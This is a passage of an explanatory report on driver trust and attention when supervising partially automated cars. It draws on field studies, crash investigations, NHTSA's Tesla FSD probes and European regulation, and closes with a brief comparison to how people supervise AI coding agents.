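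Predictions of whether a driver will keep the automation on may be accurate enough to use with some drivers, but a car would have to check them against each driver's behaviour first. Estimates of trust are not yet accurate enough to show that a particular driver is overtrusting. Suppose a car deserves a trust level of 70 in the current traffic, and it estimates the driver's trust at 80, give or take 15. The driver may be overtrusting, well calibrated or slightly undertrusting. The car would also need an accurate estimate of its own ability to handle the situation, which is hardest to get when it has failed to detect a hazard such as a cyclist.

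## What happens to supervision in everyday driving?

Few experiments on trust and attention put people in an automated car for much more than an hour. Field studies follow drivers on ordinary roads for weeks and generally find that drivers become more distracted as they get used to partial automation. Most of these studies did not report trust, so they cannot show that growing trust is the reason.

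### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, worked with MIT to lend 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared how often people ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did similar things on motorways with and without it. The preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives these shares of driving time:

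| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 people) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 people) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. But group B used the system for only 0.6 hours during the last two weeks, so its 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it spent on activities such as eating and grooming. One or two people eating breakfast could account for most of that time. Group A's data are an updated version of the data used in an earlier paper, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), so that paper is not independent confirmation.

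Group C's nearly 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist provide stronger evidence of distraction, but no evidence that it grew. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They did more motorway driving than groups A and B, and their cars had newer software. In training, the researchers had also emphasized the system's benefits to group C, but its limits to groups A and B. In Körber and colleagues' simulator experiment, similar trust-promoting information led people to watch the road less. The Volvo study can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of the software and the extra motorway driving.

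The researchers surveyed attitudes to technology before and after the month, but published only the behavioural results. They suggest that drivers became complacent as they grew comfortable with the car. That explanation fits poorly with the slight drop in use of the automation in the second half of the month, since growing trust would normally lead to more use. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they chose easy stretches, where they might have picked up a phone anyway, the comparison with driving by hand exaggerates the system's effect.

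### Learning what the car will tolerate

In another study by IIHS and MIT, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Tesla's Autopilot detected no force on the steering wheel, it reminded them to turn the wheel slightly. If they did not respond, the warnings escalated until the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers learned the timing of these warnings. They triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Drivers also looked away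 from the road and did other things more often around the reminders as the month went on.

Drivers had learned how long they could look away before they needed to nudge the wheel, so a manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive. Drivers can learn this without any change in trust, which the researchers inferred nothing about directly. By week four, a driver may know exactly when the next chime will come but think no better of the car's steering than in week one.

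The warnings were also a poor measure of attention. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Twelve of the 16 lockouts came from one person, so an average would misrepresent most of these drivers.

### Where people look before they take over

An MIT team led by Alberto Morando studied where drivers looked around the time they switched Autopilot off themselves, using 290 cases from about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving. These cases count as interventions, but many were probably routine, such as leaving a motorway.

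Drivers looked away from the road more before switching Autopilot off than afterwards, when they were driving by hand. They looked mostly down or at the central screen, and 22 percent of those glances lasted longer than two seconds. They did not compensate with longer looks at the road between glances. The researchers measured gaze but not trust.

Some of the difference may come from the situation rather than the automation. People often take control because the road is about to get harder, and they would pay more attention to a harder road in any car. Comparing these drives with ones where people drove the same stretch manually throughout would help separate the two effects.

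*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* comes closer to measuring both trust and attention. For six to eight weeks, it followed people new to Level 2 automation, recording their commutes and periodically surveying their trust. In the first session, participants paid more attention to the driving environment with the automation on than when driving by hand. This matches the first two weeks in Volvo groups A and B, and suggests that new users often watch the system closely.

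### Interventions while the car parks

In 2019, Nathan Tenhundfeld and colleagues studied interventions directly, using the automated parking feature of a real Tesla Model X. They told some participants how the feature worked and showed it to others. People who had only been told about it intervened more at first, but the rate soon levelled off and the difference disappeared. Participants also looked less at the car's central display as the session went on.

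Parking suits the beta model better than motorway driving does, because each attempt soon ends in a clear success or failure. However, Tenhundfeld and colleagues measured distrust using the interventions and how far away the car was when people intervened, so the fall in interventions cannot show that lower distrust caused it. People may just have learned what a normal parking manoeuvre looks like. A parking car also moves slowly, so hesitating for a second rarely matters.

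### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a paid operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

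The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. It did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms, so the car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, which gave the operator effectively no warning that the system had failed.

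Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about a third of the trip. Her phone was streaming a television show. Her last glance down lasted about five seconds, and she looked up roughly one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, but the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

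At 44 mph, a car that brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The operator looked up too late to stop, even if she had reacted instantly. If she needed one second to react, she had to see Herzberg at least 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

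The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Managers had video of their operators at work but rarely reviewed it. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

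Nobody measured the operator's trust. The NTSB inferred complacency from where she looked, but she could also have looked away because she was bored on a familiar test route or interested in the show. The evidence about her attention is clearer. Her only task was to supervise, yet she looked away for most of the time in which she could have intervened, and her employer had the recordings that would have revealed the habit.

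### Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can steer through city streets, obey traffic signals and change lanes. On 18 March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. The analysis is a more detailed stage of an investigation that began in October 2024.

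NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a failure that a supervisor would find especially hard to catch. FSD relies on cameras, and a separate function should detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and alert the driver. The analysis lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the function gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact, and FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

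As of early December 2026, the latest public document known from the investigation is NHTSA's letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It makes no finding of a defect. The agency writes that the drivers may not have known that visibility was too poor for FSD to handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. The first would be a failure to notice the problem, while the second would be a misunderstanding of the driver's role that could leave someone waiting for the car to act even while watching the road perfectly.

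NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025, starting with 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) covers further federal records, parts of which are blacked out.

There are also many reports of sleeping drivers. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. In November, police in Ottawa charged a driver whom an officer had seen with eyes closed and hands off the wheel, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*.

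Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It passed flares and cones and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, and that the car's data logs could show whether it was.

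If the driver's account is right, trust could have affected this crash only before he fell asleep, by making him willing to rest or to drive while tired. Once asleep, he could not decide whether to intervene. If FSD was off, the crash is not evidence about how people supervise automation.

### Why these reports cannot give rates

Calculating a rate requires a count of events and a measure of how much driving produced them. Three fatal crashes in 100 million miles is ten times the rate of three in a billion miles. The number of cars in NHTSA's analysis, 3.2 million, can't be used in place of mileage because many owners of equipped cars may rarely or never use the system. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many cars have an active subscription and how far its cars travel each month in each driving mode.

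The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes uniformly because of limits in its data, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported. For the July request, a crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. This includes crashes in which the driver switched FSD off in a last attempt to avoid a collision, but also some in which the driver had been driving by hand for ten seconds and caused the crash.

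Videos are even harder to interpret. Seventeen videos would represent 170 sleeping drivers if other people film and post one in ten, but 17,000 if they post one in a thousand. More videos in 2026 could mean more Teslas, more sleeping drivers or more people looking out for them.

Successful supervision usually leaves no public record, because when a driver brakes in time for a cyclist, there is no crash to report. Former Tesla employees told Reuters (2026) that they had seen internal clips of near-misses and last-moment takeovers, but Reuters did not see the clips. Without data on successful interventions, eight crashes could mean that drivers missed 8 of 10 failures or 8 of 800.

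### How a better car can have a less ready supervisor

A more reliable car gives its driver fewer reasons to look up. The harm depends on both the car and the driver:

missed failures per kilometre = failures per kilometre × share of failures the driver misses

The following numbers are invented, but they show how an improvement in the car could make the combination worse before it makes it better:

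| Version of the car | Failures per million km | Share the driver misses | Missed failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Improved | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Mature | 5 | 60% | 3 |

The improved car fails less than half as often as the early one, but its driver misses four times as large a share of the failures. The mature car is the safest of the three, although its driver is the least prepared. Any single failure in the mature car is much more likely to end badly, so a crash may look like proof that supervision has collapsed even while the roads are getting safer.

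When a car improves, the car and driver together become safer if failures fall by a larger factor than the share the driver misses rises. The early car's driver misses 5 percent of failures, and because no driver can miss more than 100 percent, that share can rise at most twentyfold. A car that fails less than a twentieth as often would therefore be safer even if its driver slept through every trip, provided that its failures were no more severe.

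Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, crashed his own Tesla while using FSD, with his hands on the wheel. Tech Times reports that he blames a "supervision trap", in which nearly flawless driving encourages people to relax. The mechanism is plausible, and Parasuraman's laboratory experiments on reliable automation support it, but field studies haven't yet measured the size of the effect. A 2017 update made the Volvo's lane centring work more continuously, but groups A and B used Pilot Assist too little to show whether drivers became less attentive as a result. Drivers of very reliable cars also get less practice at intervening, which would make even those who keep watching worse at it.

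### Data that would show the net effect

IIHS reports little evidence in insurance and police records that partial automation prevents crashes. The claims data come from insurers of 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but do not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so large numbers of minor low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS also compared police-reported crashes in BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 states, again without knowing whether the automation was on.

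The mileage that NHTSA has requested would provide the missing figure needed to calculate crash rates, but it would not allow a fair comparison, because NHTSA asked for miles by driving mode and model, not by type of road. If people use FSD mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, it could look safer than driving by hand even if it made no difference to safety. Researchers would need to compare miles on similar roads, at similar times of day and in similar weather, preferably by the same drivers.

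A randomized trial would handle this better. A manufacturer could switch on a new version for a random half of willing owners and delay it for the rest. Researchers would compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the automation was on, so it would not matter that drivers choose when to use it. If cars in the delayed group had 2 police-reported crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 175 million miles in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. At 12,000 miles per car per year, that would take about 15,000 cars per group for a year. Detecting the same reduction in fatal crashes, at 1 per 100 million miles, would take about 3 million cars per group for a year.

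To explain the result, researchers would also need to know how often drivers intervened and how often they should have. After each intervention, the manufacturer could replay the recorded sensor data in simulation to estimate what the car would have done on its own and whether the intervention was needed. The cabin camera could show where the driver was looking in the seconds before the intervention. A few thousand drivers could rate their trust in the car each week, so that the ratings come before the events they are meant to explain. Manufacturers already hold most of the other data.

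## Which designs and rules help a supervisor intervene when needed?

Carmakers and regulators have mostly tried to improve supervision by making drivers look at the road. Other measures correct what drivers expect of the car, help them decide when to take over, or give them less to supervise. Researchers have tested few of these measures on failures that occur without a warning from the car.

### Getting the driver to look up

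A camera in the cabin can detect that a driver is looking at her phone. The car can then warn her, warn her more insistently and finally stop. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which European countries apply to Level 2 systems, sets the latest time for each step when the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. (UNECE is the UN commission that writes the rules.)

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
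|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked her to look at the road | 69 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 111 m |
| 13 seconds | Told her to take control at once | 181 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 250 m |

Manufacturers may act sooner, but these limits are too long for the driver in the suburb. The cyclist starts to cross 60 metres ahead, and the car covers that distance in 4.3 seconds. If she looks down just as he moves off, the car can reach him before it has to give its first warning. Gaze warnings can shorten long distractions, so she is less likely to be looking down when a cyclist appears, but they cannot be relied on to make her look up in time once he has appeared.

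The regulation also leaves room for drivers to avoid warnings while barely watching the road. A car may treat a driver as attentive again after she has looked at the road for a set time, which must be at least 0.2 seconds. If a car used the minimum, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever triggering a warning. She would be watching the road only 4 percent of the time. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, but the regulation does not limit them. Tesla drivers in the IIHS and MIT study learned the timing of their car's warnings within a month, so some drivers would probably discover this pattern too.

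Lockouts are meant to deter persistent offenders. At a minimum, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip if the car has begun more than one safe stop. In the IIHS and MIT study, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing the system for a trip does not deter everyone.

Reminders to watch the road can also fail to prevent crashes. On the Swedish test track, 21 of the 76 people who received them still crashed, and most of those 21 had not looked away in the last five seconds before the crash. The reminders may have prevented other crashes, but the experiment can't show how many because nobody supervised the same car without reminders.

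### Why a warning leaves the driver's expectation unchanged

In the model by Bodala and colleagues, trust affects a driver's decision to intervene both directly and through attention. A chime that sounds when the driver has been looking away acts only on attention, because it gives her no information about whether the car will brake for a cyclist.

A chime that prompts a supervisor to look up may raise her trust in the car. Suppose she has had 9 good experiences with the car and 1 bad one, so that her trust in the beta model is 0.90. The chime itself doesn't count as an experience, but when she looks up, she nearly always sees the car driving well. If she counts each of the next 20 prompted glances as a good experience, her trust rises to 29/30, or 0.97. She may then see a cyclist in time to intervene, but be more confident than before that the car will stop for him.

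The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues in its *Briefing* that people can look ahead while thinking about something else, especially if they believe the system is working well. UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". It also warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less.

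### Correcting what the driver expects

The simplest way to change a driver's expectations of the car is to describe it accurately before she uses it. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, people given trust-promoting information took over later and crashed more often than people given trust-lowering information. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether promoting trust did harm, lowering it helped, or both.

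The test-track results are less encouraging. People trained on the car's limits crashed almost as often (27 percent) as people who received only a short manual (31 percent). Half an hour of almost perfect driving by the car may have outweighed their training. Drivers may also skip the training. The UN regulation forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's abilities, but according to its introduction, no authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material.

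A display of the car's uncertainty can update the driver's expectation during the drive. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested one with 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who had the display took control faster when they needed to. They also trusted the car less, yet spent more time looking away from the road, probably because they relied on the display for some of the monitoring.

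That is useful, but it becomes dangerous when the display is wrong. Suppose a car mishandles 1 percent of hazards, and a driver looks up whenever she thinks the chance of failure is above 0.5 percent, as in the earlier example. Without a display, she looks at every hazard. She then gets a display that flags 80 percent of the hazards the car will mishandle and 5 percent of those it will handle well. When the display shows nothing, the chance of failure is only about 0.2 percent, so she doesn't look. If looking always lets her catch a failure, she goes from missing no failures to missing 2 per 1,000 hazards. The display saves her a lot of effort, but the cyclist bears much of the added risk.

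A car cannot alert its supervisor to a failure it does not detect. For example, Tesla's function for detecting poor visibility gave no alert or a very late one in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

### Showing more or less as trust changes

Drivers have limited time to read a display, so some researchers vary how much it shows. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a POMDP like the trust-based route planner of Sheng and colleagues, but with workload hidden as well as trust, each either low or high. After each decision, the program updates the probability of each state and chooses the display with the best expected result over future decisions.

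They tested it on a simulated reconnaissance task. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission, and before entering each one they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. Half of the buildings contained gunmen. A robot that was right 70 percent of the time recommended which armour to wear, with one of three displays:

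- low transparency showed only the robot's finding and recommendation
- medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot sensed
- high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people who used all three displays, inferring trust from whether people followed the robot's recommendation and workload from how long they took to decide. People followed the recommendation 98 percent of the time when trust was high and less than 1 percent when it was low, so the model's hidden trust state is nearly the same as compliance. If the program starts with an 87 percent probability of high trust, one refusal lowers it to 13 percent, before allowing for any change in trust between decisions.

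The program weighed correct decisions against speed:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × speed reward

With ζ at 0.50, the system never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when it estimated that the person's trust was almost certainly high, to keep the person from accepting a bad recommendation.

In two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive displays led to better decisions than low transparency and faster decisions than high transparency. However, people still made the best decisions with high transparency, and they decided faster with the simpler displays than with the adaptive ones. The method offers a way to choose a balance between decision quality and speed.

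The gain in accuracy may also have little to do with trust. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so following its advice took 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while heavy armour took 7. Without further evidence, the best policy was to wear heavy armour every time, whatever the robot recommended. The thermal images helped because people could check for gunmen themselves, and a supervisor gets the same benefit by looking at the road.

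Response speed matters more in a car. In the fitted model, the average response took 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. This shows how slow people can be when they have a lot to read, but it doesn't prove that workload caused the delay, because the researchers defined workload by response time. The suburban driver has only about 1.3 seconds to respond once the car should have started to brake.

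Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) applied the method to driving in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*. They modelled people supervising a hands-off Level 2 car through a series of city intersections and choosing whether to rely on it. Unlike the reconnaissance model, this version lets trust and workload affect each other. It also accounts for how complex the scene is. It infers trust and workload from reliance and gaze, but as with other estimators, a driver may look away for reasons unrelated to either. A richer display could also draw her eyes from the road just when she needs to watch it.

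### Helping the driver decide

A takeover request makes deciding to intervene much easier because the car signals that it needs help. An earlier request gives the driver more time to understand the scene. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. After a request, drivers on public roads in Gothenburg took about 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as in manual driving, so even seven seconds may be short.

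To request a takeover early, the car must predict its own failure. Giving ten seconds' notice at 50 km/h means recognizing a problem 139 metres away, and at that distance the car will often be wrong. Drivers would learn to ignore the requests if too many were false. If the requests are reliable, drivers can learn to wait for one before intervening, as every participant did in the simulator study by Wang, Wang and colleagues. That habit would be dangerous in a car that sometimes fails without warning.

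Another approach is to tell the driver which hazards she must always handle herself. Lee and colleagues told drivers that every hazard was their responsibility, yet people still acted later than when driving by hand. Knowing she is responsible does not remove a driver's reluctance to switch off the system for a pedestrian who may stop at the kerb. Letting her brake gently without cancelling the automation might reduce that reluctance. Currently, if the driver brakes harder than the system, the UN regulation requires her to take a further action before speed assistance resumes.

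### A car that talks to its driver

Besides sounding a chime, a car with a language model could explain a manoeuvre, ask whether the driver is ready and choose its next message based on the answer. Feng argues that such a car changes the driver behaviour it is meant to measure. In the paper's main example, a driver is watching a film as the car nears roadworks, and the car asks him to stop the film and check the road. He looks up briefly and says that he is ready. His glance may mean that he understands the scene, or only that he did as he was asked. His answer may express confidence in the car or a wish to be cooperative.

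Asking drivers to look at the roadworks can make a glance weaker evidence that they are ready to take over. In an invented example, half of all drivers are ready. Without a prompt, 60 percent of ready drivers and 20 percent of unready ones look, so a driver who looks has a 75 percent chance of being ready. If the car asks them to look, 95 percent of ready drivers and 90 percent of unready ones do so, and the chance is only 51 percent. A program trained on unprompted glances would still estimate 75 percent, which is far too high.

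The car could ask a harder question that a driver who had merely complied might get wrong, such as which lane is open. But at 100 km/h the car travels 111 metres during a four-second exchange, and thinking about the answer may distract the driver from the road. Feng proposes that the car ask only when the answer is worth more to the driving decision than the time and attention it takes, and that the same program plan both the conversation and the driving.

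Conversation with the car could also distort a driver's trust. If the car apologizes smoothly after a driving mistake, the driver might regain confidence before the car's driving improves. Good route advice might make the driver trust the car's braking. Feng presents this second effect only as something to investigate.

The paper reports no new experiment, but its argument implies that researchers should record every prompt and every time the car withheld one. If a car prompts drivers mainly on easy roads, prompted drivers will appear to perform better even if the prompts do nothing. Randomizing when the car prompts would solve this. Researchers should also test any estimator of driver readiness on new styles of conversation as well as new drivers, and check its output against what drivers understand and how well they then take control.

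These measures mainly help in Level 3 cars, which can keep driving themselves while they communicate with the supervisor. When a hazard such as a cyclist requires immediate intervention, there is no time for a conversation.

### Leaving less to supervise

Slower driving gives the supervisor more time to intervene without requiring her to change. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved reducing the margin by which Tesla's system may exceed the speed limit in Europe from 50 to 10 percent. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. If the cyclist moves off 60 metres ahead, the supervisor has 1.4 seconds to start braking hard when travelling at 75 km/h, compared with 2.8 seconds at 55 km/h.

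Automatic emergency braking is a backup for when both the main system and the driver fail, and the UN regulation requires it in every car the regulation covers. Only one of the first 30 participants on the Swedish test track had started to steer by the time the car braked by itself, so most of them evidently depended on that braking.

Emergency braking helps less if it fails for the same reason as the main system. For example, if a driver misses 30 percent of failures and emergency braking misses 10 percent of those, 3 percent of all failures go uncaught. If both systems rely on the same cameras and glare blinds the cameras, emergency braking might miss 60 percent of the failures the driver misses, leaving 18 percent of all failures uncaught.

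Some designs keep the driver physically involved. Holding the wheel did not visibly help on the test track, but it may save time in emergencies that require steering because the driver's hands are already in place.

The driver of a Level 3 car doesn't have to spot the automation's errors but must still take over on request. A vehicle with no human fallback must reach a safe stop on its own, and nobody inside will correct a mistake it doesn't detect. Whether such a vehicle is safer depends on how much less often it fails than a car whose driver sometimes catches errors.

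### What Europe requires

UN Regulation 171 mostly addresses the driver's attention. Its original text requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If her hands are off the wheel for five seconds, the car must prompt her to put them back, though it may wait up to five seconds longer if the camera confirms that she is watching the road. Looking at the instrument panel doesn't count as watching the road. The EU has separate requirements for distraction warnings. Under the technical rules published by the Council of the EU, these warnings must return to normal operation each time the driver starts the car.

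Regulators are relaxing the requirement to hold the wheel. An April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let cars go without asking drivers to keep their hands on it on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Hands-off systems from BMW and Ford already have European approvals, RDW notes. In the United States, IIHS gave Ford's BlueCruise and a BMW system its lowest safety rating, "poor", according to ETSC's *EU approves 'hands off' level 2 driving systems despite safety fears*.

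Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for car buyers. It can't ban a weak system, but a poor rating can embarrass the carmaker. Its 2026 protocols reward cars that track the driver's eyes and head, adjust their assistance when she is distracted, and stop safely if she doesn't respond. Its separate gradings of assisted driving also consider what carmakers lead drivers to expect. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* praises Porsche's handbook and promotional material for clearly explaining the system's limits.

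On 10 April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD (Supervised), under Regulation 171 (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised*, 2026). The approval also relies on an EU exemption for new technology that existing rules do not cover. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, the system differs from most others on the market because the driver does not have to be physically involved in the driving at all times.

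RDW's safety case depends heavily on monitoring the driver. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary discussion in June, states that "continuous and strict monitoring" makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and had Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By then, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres without what RDW calls a relevant incident.

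That record is too short to be conclusive. It averages 600 kilometres per car, so most of these drivers were still new to the system, and field studies suggest that new users watch more closely than they do later. Even with no incidents in 24 million kilometres, the true incident rate could plausibly be as high as one per 8 million kilometres. In ordinary driving, a death typically occurs less than once per 100 million kilometres, so the record provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

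In November the Dutch regulator RDW approved stricter driver monitoring for cars with Tesla's newer computer. The car will warn inattentive drivers earlier, and a lapse during a manoeuvre will count as a full violation, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Drivers will have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal. RDW tested the changes on a track and on public roads and found no negative effects, but this does not show that drivers intervene sooner.

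Tesla has also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name may correct buyers' expectations more than the earlier warnings, but an owner who has watched the car drive well for months will probably pay little attention to it. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* lists ten other EU countries that accept the Dutch approval. EU member states may vote on 15 December on approval for the whole bloc, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

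### How US practice differs

The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and there is no federal standard for how a Level 2 car must monitor its driver. NHTSA acts when it suspects a defect.

| | Tesla's system under the Dutch approval | Tesla's system in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | RDW tests the system and checks significant updates | Tesla certifies its own cars |
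| Hands | Required above 130 km/h after the November update | Not required at any speed |
| Warnings | Earlier after the November update | Tesla has relaxed its reminders |
| After release | Monthly reports to RDW | Mandatory crash reports, with investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB |

The rule about checking updates comes from an RDW official quoted in The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). It matters because an update can suddenly leave a driver trusting the system too much or too little.

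US drivers have also heard mixed messages about texting. In late 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla would soon effectively allow texting while using FSD, and later said that it depended on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and UA.News reports that NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post. Drivers who believe that Tesla is comfortable with texting could pay less attention to the road and, because they expect the car to cope, be less ready to intervene.

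The US is better at learning from crashes. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB, whose report on the Tempe crash showed how the operator, the software and the company had each failed. European regulators examine a system more closely before release, but they are less able to find out why a supervisor failed to intervene.

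### Supervising other AI agents

A related pattern appears among people who supervise AI coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which can ask permission before it acts or proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, so fewer approvals need not mean less supervision. But people who keep using the tool may differ from those who stop, and may give it harder work. The figures also don't include how many necessary interruptions users missed. That number matters most for a driver, who has to notice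 a mistake within a second or two, whereas a programmer can often undo one an hour later.
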